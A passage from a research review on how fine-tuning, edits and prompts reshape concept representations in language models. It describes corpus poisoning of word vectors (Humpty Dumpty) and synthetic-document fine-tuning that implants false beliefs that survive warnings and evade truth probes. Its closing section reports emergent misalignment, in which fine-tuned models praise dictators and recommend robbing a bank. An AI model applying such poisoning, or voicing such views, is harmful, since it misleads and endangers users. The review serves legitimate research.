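A model that ranked the ten answers at random would average 4.5. One that had learned which five answers are colours, but not which colour goes with which profession, would average 2. Of the 20 results for wrong or arbitrary pairings, 17 are below 2 and ten are below 1. Most of the models therefore extended most of the pairings to new people, though some did so weakly. Qwen-2-7B did no better than chance on the wrong languages.

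The near-perfect results for real languages are less informative about fine-tuning, because the models probably already knew that people in Paris speak French. The arbitrary pairings are better evidence that fine-tuning itself formed the link, because nothing in ordinary text links a particular sport to a particular kind of music. They are also closer to the case of joy and vermilion. But these results concern only the five models' output, since Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the vectors for a profession and its colour had moved closer together.

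### Why arbitrary pairings spread

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single attention layer. A value matrix transforms the vectors that attention selects, and an output matrix then transforms the result. Mathematicians often replace the two matrices with their product to simplify analysis, and the product can represent exactly the same functions. The researchers trained both versions on 80 people, four for each of 20 pairings of attributes. Only one person in each group of four appeared with both attributes. Both versions memorised the training facts perfectly, but only the version with two matrices generalised, answering every question about the remaining people correctly.

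The difference comes from which solution training reaches. Many matrices fit the training facts, and gradient descent tends towards one whose entries have a small sum of squares. If the model has two matrices, the smallest possible sum of their squared entries depends instead on the nuclear norm of their product. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up the matrix.

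A small table shows why this matters. Let the rows stand for Alice and Raul and the columns for Paris and Java. Alice has a 1 in both columns, and Raul has a 1 for Paris and an unknown number x for Java:

| x | Square root of the sum of squares | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The sum of squares is smallest when x, Raul's entry for Java, is 0, but the nuclear norm is smallest when x is 1, because the two rows are then identical and a single pattern describes the whole table. Training the two matrices separately therefore fills in Java for Raul, whether or not living in Paris has anything to do with programming in Java.

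Huang and colleagues also proved how strongly the pairing spreads, assuming that the attention weights are fixed. They measured the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and the score of a wrong one, on a scale where the training facts have a margin of at least 1. If m people per pairing appear with both attributes and n people with only one, the margin for the missing attribute is at least

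min(√(m/n), 1)

With 20% of the people in the first group, this is √(0.2/0.8), or 0.5. With 1%, it is still √(1/99), or about 0.1. In the one-matrix version, the margin between the right second attribute and any other is exactly zero. Further training scales up all the scores, so in theory even a small positive margin eventually makes the right answer likely.

The proof covers only one simplified layer, but the argument may apply to actual transformers because they also have separate value and output matrices. In the small experiment, the people's input vectors were perpendicular by design. Alice's and Raul's vectors became similar only after the two matrices transformed them, so comparing their embeddings would have shown no similarity.

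Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't explain their maps, because it concerns gaps that training has to fill, and a model that memorises every edge of a graph has none.

### What happens to other facts when one fact changes

If a model stores facts on a map, changing one may displace others. Knowledge editing methods change a model's weights directly so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, such as who the president is. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied the side effects of such edits in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on facts about 2,048 artificial entities, arranged in a ring in three different random orders. Each fact stated which entity stood one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another in one of the three orders. The model's hidden states came to mirror the rings.

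The researchers then edited single facts, such as which entity comes after entity 123. The model gave the new answer, but the hidden states of entities not involved in the edit also moved, and the ring became distorted or broke up. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. The damage increased with the distance between the old and new answers in the ring. The model also became worse at recalling and combining other facts. Editing facts about the days of the week had similar effects in pretrained Llama and Mamba models, and preliminary tests with countries and their cities gave consistent results.

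If a model stored facts in a pure lookup table, changing one entry would not have to affect the rest. If it arranges entities in a ring, a new fact that makes two distant entities neighbours does not fit, so either the fact stays an exception or other entities have to move. The experiment shows that imposing one link can disturb many others, but ordinary training on text about joy and vermilion might not have this effect, because editing methods force a new fact into selected weights, while ordinary training takes many small steps on varied text.

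### Unrelated words in one prompt

Text can also change a model's hidden states within a single prompt, without changing the weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment, in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. (This Park is not the one who proposed the causal inner product.) They placed 16 common, unrelated words, such as apple, sand and math, at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving from each word to one directly beside, above or below it, and gave the resulting sequence to Llama-3.1-8B. Any neighbour of the last word is a correct continuation.

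For each word, the researchers averaged the hidden states from its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid. The same happened with words arranged in a ring. In layer 6, apple and orange were fairly close together, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

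To measure this, the researchers used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words:

E = Σ A(i, j) |h(i) − h(j)|²

The sum runs over all pairs of words, h(i) is the average hidden state for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose four words form a ring in the order apple, sand, math, bird, and their hidden states lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the hidden states follow the same order around the square, all four links have length 1, and the energy is 8 because the sum counts each link twice. If sand and math swap places, two of the links become diagonals, and the energy rises to 12. Low energy alone doesn't show that the hidden states match the graph, because the energy would also be zero if all the words had the same hidden state. Later work therefore divides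 the energy by the same sum over all pairs, whether or not they are neighbours, which gives 0.5 for the right order and 0.75 for the wrong one.

The energy fell as the walk grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. In a later reproduction of the experiment on the four-by-four grid, the model needed about 1,000 words of context before it gave 90% of its probability to valid next words. Larger grids required longer walks. Park and colleagues give a formula for comparison, by which a program that could name a neighbour of any word it had seen once would reach 99% after about 75 words.

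When the words already had a strong order, a new order did not replace it. Park and colleagues placed the days of the week, which already form a ring in the model's hidden states, on a new ring in a scrambled order. The model's output learned to follow the new order, but the old ring still occupied the two directions with the most variance, and the new ring appeared in the next two. A researcher who plotted only the first two directions would have missed the new ring.

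### Is the grid a cause or a by-product?

Park and colleagues suggested that the model works out the graph's structure and then uses it to predict the next word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. A transformer's attention step has several parallel parts called heads. Some heads copy information from the previous token, and others, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what came next. Together they form an induction circuit. If bird followed apple earlier, the circuit predicts bird after apple again. In a random walk, this rule always yields a valid neighbour.

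The researchers tested this by switching off some of the model's 1,024 heads. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.60 without the top four induction heads, to 0.40 without the top 32, and to 0.30 without the top 32 previous-token heads. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. The hidden states still formed a grid without the top 32 induction heads, but the grid disappeared without the previous-token heads.

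Copying from the previous token can produce the grid by itself. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so copying from it mixes a word's average hidden state with those of its neighbours. The researchers imitated this by giving each word a random vector and adding the mean of its neighbours' vectors. One step was enough to reveal the grid. For ten words on a ring, starting with perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine after one step is 0.67 between neighbours, 0.17 between words two places apart, which share a neighbour, and 0 between words further apart.

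This account leaves open why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found signs that copying is not the whole explanation. When they mixed walks on two different graphs in one prompt, the model's hidden states represented both graphs at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. Transferring late-layer hidden states from one prompt to another also transferred almost all of the model's preference for one graph over the other. The researchers concluded that induction circuits and some inference of the overall structure probably operate in parallel.

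### Using the new arrangement

A model that has really learned the grid should be able to answer other questions about it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models (three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B). In one test, the models either continued a walk or received it in a user's message and had to reply with the next word. Their hidden states reflected the graph about equally well in both cases, but the models did much worse when they had to reply.

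In a second, harder test, the prompt followed the walk with several examples of a rule, such as a word followed by the word two rows below it, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy was only about 40%. For a rule that moves one row, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would be right about 33% of the time. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The words' hidden states also reflected the grid less clearly in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues describe the arrangement as largely inert, meaning it is present in the hidden states but the model does not use it.

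They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025 that write out their reasoning. Given 1,500 words of context, these models outperformed the open models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both versions of Gemini were almost perfect when the prompt explicitly described the grid.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, later found that adding demonstrations to the prompt can help. Before the actual question, they inserted up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, rule examples and answer. These used the same kind of grid but arranged the fruit names on it differently, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy rose in all nine models tested.

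The demonstrations did not make the hidden states match the grid any better. The Dirichlet energy and the accuracy of a probe for neighbouring words stayed about the same, even with walks of only 48 to 80 words. But the directions that represented the grid changed, and a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues also removed the grid information from the hidden states. Relative to removing random directions, this reduced the probability of the right answer more when the prompt contained demonstrations than when it did not. The model therefore relied more on the grid arrangement when given demonstrations, although the arrangement was also present without them. The researchers note that other factors, such as ruling out wrong answers, also contributed to the improvement.

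### Changes in the weights and changes in the context

The model represents the grid of words such as apple and sand only while the walk is in the prompt. Its embeddings don't change, so in a new conversation it again represents apple as a fruit. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on a graph's edges, the embeddings themselves changed, so the new neighbours remained close in every later prompt.

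Models also seem to use links stored in their weights more easily than links given in a prompt. They could find paths through graphs of 50,000 nodes stored in their weights but failed on tiny graphs in the prompt. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model trained on a single graph in the first case but met a new graph in every prompt in the second. Still, Lepori and colleagues' results also suggest that models find it hard to use a structure they have just seen in a prompt. A later section compares prompts and training more directly, by measuring how each primes a model to use particular words.

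Lasting changes to a model's weights carry a greater risk of side effects than changes made in the prompt. The clearest example is the days of the week, whose order researchers have changed in both ways. Giving a scrambled order in the prompt added a second ring and left the original intact, whereas editing the weights distorted the original ring.

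## Experiments that insert chosen texts into a model's training

Knowledge editing forces a new fact into selected weights, whereas ordinary training on chosen texts is closer to how models normally acquire associations. Comparing a model before and after such training therefore gives the most direct evidence on whether exposure brings concepts together. Only some of these experiments compared vectors, though. Others recorded only what the model wrote or how probable it made certain words, and one used probes to read a property other than closeness from the hidden states.

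### Adding and removing documents in word-vector training

The earliest of these experiments used word vectors. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much each document in a corpus contributes to a measured gender bias. It measured internal distance with the effect size d of the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close two groups of words lie to male and female words. The groups might be school subjects such as algebra and arts such as poetry. A document's contribution is d for the whole corpus minus d for the corpus without that document. If d is 1.20 with an article and 1.17 without it, the article contributes 0.03.

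Their vectors came from GloVe, a program that first counts how often each pair of words occurs near each other and then fits vectors to the logarithms of the counts:

w(i) · u(j) + b(i) + c(j) ≈ log X(i, j)

Here X(i, j) is the count for words i and j, w(i) is the vector of word i, u(j) is a second vector for word j, and b and c are offsets. Each pair has a weight of (X/100)^0.75, up to a maximum of 1, so training penalizes errors on common pairs more. If joy and vermilion occur together ten times and a researcher adds 100 sentences that contain both, the target for the pair rises from 2.3 to 4.7 and its weight rises from 0.18 to 1.

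Retraining the vectors for every document would take far too long. Brunet and colleagues therefore held everything fixed except the vectors w, so that each word's vector depends only on that word's own counts. Removing a document then changes only the vectors of words that occur in it, and only those in the association test affect d. They estimated each new vector in one step, using the change in the slope of the loss and the loss's curvature.

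*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) describes a test of a method for predicting how removing documents from the training text changes the closeness of groups of words. The test used Simple English Wikipedia and New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. The predictions were very accurate when compared with the results of removing sets of documents and retraining. Particular texts can therefore measurably affect this closeness.

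The size of the effect is less certain, because *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that the association test systematically overestimates bias. The paper also compares word2vec's vectors with their training text, using a different measure. Training amplified the gender association of words with a gender stereotype, but on average it did not make most words more gendered than they were in the text.

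In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) added text instead of removing it. Developers often train word vectors on public sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter. Schuster and colleagues showed that someone who can modify the corpus can control where new and existing words end up, and therefore how close they are to other words inside the model. Their method covers both relations described earlier, direct co-occurrence and shared contexts. For example, an attacker could bring vermilion closer to joy by writing sentences that contain both words, or by using vermilion where joy would normally appear, as in "her heart filled with vermilion".

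### "Movie" and "book"

A similar experiment on a transformer moved two everyday words among words that have little to do with them. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They filtered the training reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. Before and after training, they gave the model single words and ranked the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to each word's last-layer vector:

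| Word | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, online, picture | baffled, flawed, overwhelmed, disappointing |
| book | cook, store, feel, meat | benefited, perfect, reassured, amazingly |

To measure the change, they had a model trained on unfiltered reviews estimate how positive each neighbour was, then averaged the difference between old and new neighbours over the 100 nearest. On a scale from 0 to 100, "movie", the word the filter targeted, scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. Its near-synonym "film" had been one of its closest neighbours but scored 0.03 in both cases, so training on the filtered reviews did not move the two words together.

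The shared label explains the new neighbours. "Movie" and "disappointing" both predict a negative label, much as coffee and tea both appear in similar contexts, so training favours similar last-layer vectors for them. The effect also appeared when only 80% or 90% of the reviews fitted the pattern, and it became clearer as the proportion rose.

An unexpected association can also form by accident. In a collection of online comments that Chew and colleagues had not filtered, 94% of those that mentioned Canada were toxic. Before training, the neighbours of "Canada" included "Spain", "Australia" and "Italy", and afterwards they included "ridiculous", "stupid" and "hypocrisy".

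The researchers also measured how accurately the model labelled reviews. After training on filtered reviews, it correctly labelled 95.7% of similarly filtered test reviews but only 53.3% of unfiltered reviews that contained "book" or "movie", which is little better than guessing. Penalising changes to the model's parameters reduced the score for "movie" to 4.83 and raised accuracy on the unfiltered reviews to 91.3%. Penalising changes to the vectors themselves reduced the score further, to 2.28, but raised accuracy to only 85.7%. When the researchers froze RoBERTa and trained just the final classifier, the word vectors could not change, yet accuracy was 12.2 points lower on the unfiltered reviews than on the filtered ones. The model's output can therefore depend on a false association without any change in the distance between words.

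The result may not apply directly to joy and vermilion, for two reasons. First, RoBERTa was learning to choose between two labels, which favours sorting words into two groups, whereas a model that predicts the next word has to distinguish "movie" from "disappointing". Second, each vector was an average over the word and the markers at the start and end of the input. Those markers may also encode the predicted label, which would exaggerate how far the word itself had moved.

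The change may also be confined to part of the model. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) sorted the hidden states of words in BERT and two related models into 600 clusters per layer, before and after fine-tuning. They counted a cluster as preserved if it shared at least 95% of its words with a cluster in the original model. When the models were fine-tuned on the sentiment of film reviews, many clusters survived in the lower layers but almost none in the top layers. Some of the top clusters now consisted almost entirely of words from positive sentences or from negative ones, which was not true of any cluster before fine-tuning. Someone who examined only the last layer would overestimate how much the whole model had changed.

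### One surprising text

Sun and colleagues trained models to predict the next word, so their experiments come closer to the question about joy and vermilion, though they measured only the models' output. They chose three keywords from each of four themes, for example vermilion, mauve and purple from colours, and haggis, ramen and spaghetti from foods. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 110 texts for each of the 12 keywords, 1,320 in all. The texts fall into 11 categories, ranging from true statements through fantastical stories to stories with their words in random order. The keyword normally comes at the end.

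The researchers ran a separate experiment for each text. While a model was learning to follow instructions, they replaced one of the eight examples in each training batch with the text, for 20 batches in a row. They also did this for 40 batches while a model trained on Wikipedia. The models were two sizes of PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned model called FLAN, Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, all small by the standards of 2026.

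They calculated two scores from the probability of the keyword. The memorisation score uses the beginning of the training text as the prompt:

memorisation = P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training)

The priming score is the average of the same ratio over a set of other prompts from the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". With invented probabilities for vermilion, it might work out like this:

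| Prompt about the colour of | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| sand | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 |
| polluted water | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 50 |
| human skin | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 20 |

The priming score is (200 + 50 + 20)/3, or 90, but the average probability of vermilion after training is only about 1%. The score would also be 90 if one prompt had a ratio of 268 and the other two had not changed. The effect was still visible in what the models wrote. After training on the text about joy, one model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

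Sun and colleagues then tested whether they could predict, before training, how much priming a text would cause. They compared eight measures, including the text's length, how easy it is to read, and the model's loss on it. The best predictor was the probability the model assigned, before training, to the keyword in the text. Texts caused very little priming unless this probability was below about 0.001. The relationship held for all the models.

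This result isn't an artefact of how the score is calculated. All 110 texts for vermilion shared one set of test prompts, and each model started from the same probabilities, so their priming scores can differ only because of the probabilities after training. Comparing vermilion with teacher could be misleading, because a rare word's probability has more room to rise than a common one's.

Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the test prompts came from another theme, such as countries or jobs instead of colours, so the training did not make vermilion more likely equally in all contexts. When the researchers inserted two texts from different themes at once, each primed as strongly as it did alone.

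These results do not show that joy and vermilion moved closer together. The prompts about sand and water don't mention joy, so the priming score measures how far vermilion spreads to other questions about colour. The prompt for the memorisation score includes joy, but it also contains the rest of the text, including a passage about hurricanes. Neither score compares joy with grief or any other feeling.

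### Why surprising texts might prime more

Learning an improbable word may affect other prompts more because it requires a larger change to the model. A word's probability P depends on its score relative to all other tokens combined, which is log(P/(1 − P)). To bring a keyword to a probability of 0.9, training has to raise this quantity by 4.4 if the word starts at 0.1, by 9.1 if it starts at 0.001, and by 13.7 if it starts at 0.00001. This calculation doesn't explain a threshold at 0.001, because the required change grows steadily as the starting probability falls.

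Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by following both scores over the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, texts that raised the memorisation score more also raised the priming score more, as the explanation predicts. This pattern did not appear in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they still do not understand the mechanism.

They also put each text in the prompt instead of training on it. They introduced it as a strange but true story with "numerous strange consequences", then added one of the test prompts. The link between a keyword's initial probability and priming was much weaker than after training, although it was somewhat visible for a few keywords, such as electrician. This fits the finding that putting a scrambled week in Llama's prompt left the original order of the days intact, while editing its weights distorted that order.

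### Two ways to reduce priming

If surprise causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tested this by rewriting texts to lead up to the keyword through related words. One original text claims that ripe bananas are vermilion. The new version first calls them "a bright red-orange color" and then names vermilion, which makes the word much easier to predict without changing the claim. For each keyword, they rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming, 48 in total. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts.

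The rewriting also makes the texts longer and more varied, which might have reduced priming by itself. The researchers therefore compared it with two other kinds of rewriting, one that rephrased and reordered the sentences and one that stated what would follow if the claim were true. The rewriting that led up to the keyword reduced priming the most, which supports the idea that surprise helps cause priming.

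The second remedy, which came from an unexpected result, is to discard the largest changes that training makes to a model's parameters. Other researchers had found that a small share of these changes is often enough to learn a task, and Sun and colleagues confirmed that keeping only the largest 15% preserved both memorisation and priming. When they instead discarded the largest 8%, the median priming score in PaLM 2 fell by 96%, while memorisation was largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Learning a text and spreading its keyword to other prompts must therefore depend on partly different parameter changes, but Sun and colleagues cannot explain why the largest changes matter more for spreading.

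### How many repetitions it takes

Priming takes very few repetitions. In another test, Sun and colleagues showed PaLM 2 a text once every 20 batches, or one example in 160. After three presentations, texts with improbable keywords were already priming more than the others. The pattern also held at spacings from every batch to one batch in 50.

*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, measured how long such a text stays in a model's memory. The group inserted five false facts, each a paragraph with several keywords, into the fine-tuning data of a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters. They wrote 200 versions of each fact so that no wording had to be repeated. They again measured only the model's output, mainly whether it predicted the keywords correctly.

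After 200 presentations, the model could still recall the facts 10,000 training steps later, with no further presentations. After only ten, recall fell quickly at first, but the model could still recall some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. Presentations spaced 1,200 steps apart were also enough for perfect recall of the keywords.

The type of text mattered as well as the number of repetitions. The model remembered the false facts much longer than ordinary texts with the same keywords, or the same false facts with their words in random order. The false facts also caused more priming. For instance, after learning that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, the model used 79 in answers about how fast mammals run. The result for scrambled texts does not fit a simple rule that surprise causes priming, because keywords in a random sequence should be hard to predict. But the experiment used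 only five facts, so it is weak evidence against the pattern that the group later found in 1,320 texts.

The 2024 paper also compared the changes that training made to the weights. Two successive blocks of ten presentations changed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.88. The changes due to a false fact and those due to the rest of the fine-tuning had a cosine of only 0.003. This may help explain why later training erased the facts so slowly. However, these cosines do not measure the distance between concepts.

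All these figures come from training with small batches, which give each text a large influence. In a batch of eight, one text makes up an eighth of the examples, and most of the 2024 experiments used batches of two. Pretraining batches are far larger, so a text that appeared three times in a pretraining corpus would probably have much less effect.

### Implanting a whole fact

A model can repeat a word from a claim where it doesn't belong without treating the claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training can make a model use a false claim the way it uses facts it has already learned. The study measured the models' output and examined their hidden states, but it did not measure the distance between two chosen concepts.

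To train a claim into a model, Slocum and colleagues started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, the description might explain what the extra heat does. A language model proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and specific documents of each type, then wrote them and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They call the method synthetic document fine-tuning.

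The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time. Most of them affected much more than the model's answers to direct questions. The model trained on a false claim about cake used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and a false claim about gravity changed another model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Models also kept most of the claims after a warning that they had just been trained on something false, and after a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

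The researchers varied the documents to find out what made the claims stick:

- Consistency and directness mattered most. Revising poor documents to state the claim clearly and agree with the background description helped much more than making them realistic.
- Variety made little difference to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect reasoning. The number of documents was the same in each case.
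- Credibility hardly mattered. Attributing the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all gave about the same result.
- The effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones.

Warnings in the documents had surprisingly little effect. Even when each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false, the models came to accept all but the least plausible claims, even though they could recognise the documents as false when asked. The exception was training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. Without those instructions, it no longer asserted the claim.

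Most failures involved claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The probability the model assigned to a false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests.

This result is compatible with the one for single texts, where improbable keywords had the larger effect, because the two experiments measured different things. A high priming score means that a word appears where it does not belong, whereas Slocum and colleagues tested whether a claim guides the model's answers to relevant questions. A model could start describing unrelated things as vermilion and still deny, when challenged, that joy has a colour.

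### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using general knowledge unrelated to the implanted claims. After synthetic document fine-tuning, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The main exceptions were again the least plausible claims.

But the probes gave similar results when the researchers had only put the claim in the model's instructions, and the model often abandoned claims introduced that way when someone argued against them. Such probes are therefore a poor guide to how firmly a model will stick to a claim.

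For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained it. They then searched for any single direction that separates false statements from true ones, including the implanted ones. Each time, they trained the probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one:

| Type of false claim | Example | Did the probe detect it? |
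|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

For the most plausible claims, the probe could not distinguish the implanted falsehoods from facts. Where it could, the researchers suspect that it picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style, since these documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The difference therefore need not mean that the model "disbelieves" the claim.

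Truth probes also don't measure how close concepts are. A probe may classify a statement about cakes and 450°F as true whether or not the hidden states for "cake" and "450" have become more similar. The probes show that training changed how the model represents the statement as a whole, but not whether it changed how the model represents the individual concepts.

### Traces of the training in unrelated text

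The training also had a side effect that resembles priming. One claim concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the synthetic documents alone and asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, it brought up Relyvrio. Their standard method made such intrusions rarer in two ways. It mixed in ordinary web pages, and it started each synthetic document with a short tag that the model saw but was not trained to predict. The model could then learn to raise the subject mainly after the tag.

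The side effect also appeared inside the models. The researchers ran 2,000 samples of ordinary web text through a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, before and after training it on the synthetic documents alone, and averaged the change in its hidden states at one layer. When they translated this average change into words, many of the top 20 were related to the implanted claim, although the web text was not. When they added more of the average change to the trained model's hidden states, the model produced text resembling the synthetic documents. Training on one subject can therefore leave a readable trace in a model's hidden states for text on any subject.

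A shift of this kind, like any offset that all vectors share, can raise the cosine between unrelated concepts. A researcher who had trained the model on texts about joy and vermilion might therefore conclude that the texts had linked the two, even though control pairs would also have moved closer.

Using fewer synthetic documents weakened these traces, but it also made the models accept the claims less. Adding more ordinary text weakened the traces without reducing acceptance of the claims.

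### Changing a model's map of sensory concepts

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of many concepts before and after fine-tuning. They gave the model one word at a time and asked how strongly people experience the concept through each of six senses, including sight and hearing, and through five kinds of bodily action, such as moving the hands. The answers, on a scale from 0 to 5, give each word a vector of 11 numbers. They then fine-tuned the model on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others.

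The rank correlation between the distances separating the model's rating vectors and those separating the human ones rose from 0.192 before training to 0.724 afterwards. The test words were not among the training words, so the model had not simply memorised their ratings.

The improvement carried over between languages and between kinds of experience. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words from 0.192 to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the correlation for bodily actions also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345. Training on multiple-choice questions about the senses helped much less.

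Wu and colleagues describe the result as a reorganisation of the model's internal representations, partly because the words rated most accurately before training were not generally the ones rated most accurately afterwards. But their vectors consist of the model's answers, so the study measured output. The fine-tuning may have rearranged the hidden states or taught the model to convert existing information into better ratings. As with the frozen RoBERTa model, output can change considerably while the internal vectors stay the same.

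None of these experiments trained a next-word model on texts that link two chosen concepts and then measured the distance between those concepts in its hidden states. The vermilion texts would suit such a test, because the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 7B are public. A researcher could measure the distance between joy and vermilion at every layer, before and after training, for texts on either side of the 0.001 threshold. If the two concepts moved closer only where priming was strong, that would suggest that the movement and the priming share a cause. If the model began to describe sand and water as vermilion while the distance between joy and vermilion stayed the same, the priming would more likely come from how the model completes sentences about colour.

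## Experiments in which narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

When Sun and colleagues' models described polluted water as vermilion, they were repeating a word from their training text. But in other experiments, training on one subject changed what a model wrote about subjects the training texts never mention. Some researchers explain this by how close concepts lie inside the model. If two concepts have overlapping directions, training that strengthens one should also strengthen the other. Closeness would then cause unexpected associations rather than result from training.

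### Insecure code and old bird names

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means harmful or contrary to what the developers intended. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training texts presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone cannot be the cause.

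Training on bad advice has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After the training on car maintenance, the model's first suggestion for making money quickly was to rob a bank.

In a more benign experiment from the same year, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only 208 examples, each pairing a request to name a bird species with a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. The model then cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38. In another experiment, a model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave pro-Israel answers to political questions. An SAE analysis found that features for Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food had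 not.

The amount of emergent misalignment varies between models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on the educational version produced more misaligned answers, 4.5 to 8.0%, which reverses the original result. Small details of the data can also make results misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models at first seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones. With matched lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

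### An explanation from overlapping features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, trace emergent misalignment to superposition, in which feature directions overlap. They treat a hidden state h as a sum of feature directions d(i), each multiplied by the strength f(i) of that feature:

h ≈ Σ f(i) d(i)

Suppose that training on insecure code pushes the hidden state a distance α along the direction of an insecure-code feature:

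Δh ≈ α d(insecure)

The strength of any other feature j then changes by

Δf(j) ≈ α d(j) · d(insecure)

If all directions have length 1, the dot product is the cosine. With α = 10, a toxic feature with a cosine of 0.2 to the insecure-code feature rises by 2, while a perpendicular feature stays the same. This is the interference seen in toy networks, except that it occurs during training. The derivation is a rough approximation because training changes hidden states indirectly, through the weights, and rarely pushes them along a single feature.

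To test the idea, Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on either secure or insecure code. The two kinds differ mainly in file permissions. For example, the insecure version may let every user of a computer change a file. The researchers then asked each model eight questions, such as "What is your wish?", and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

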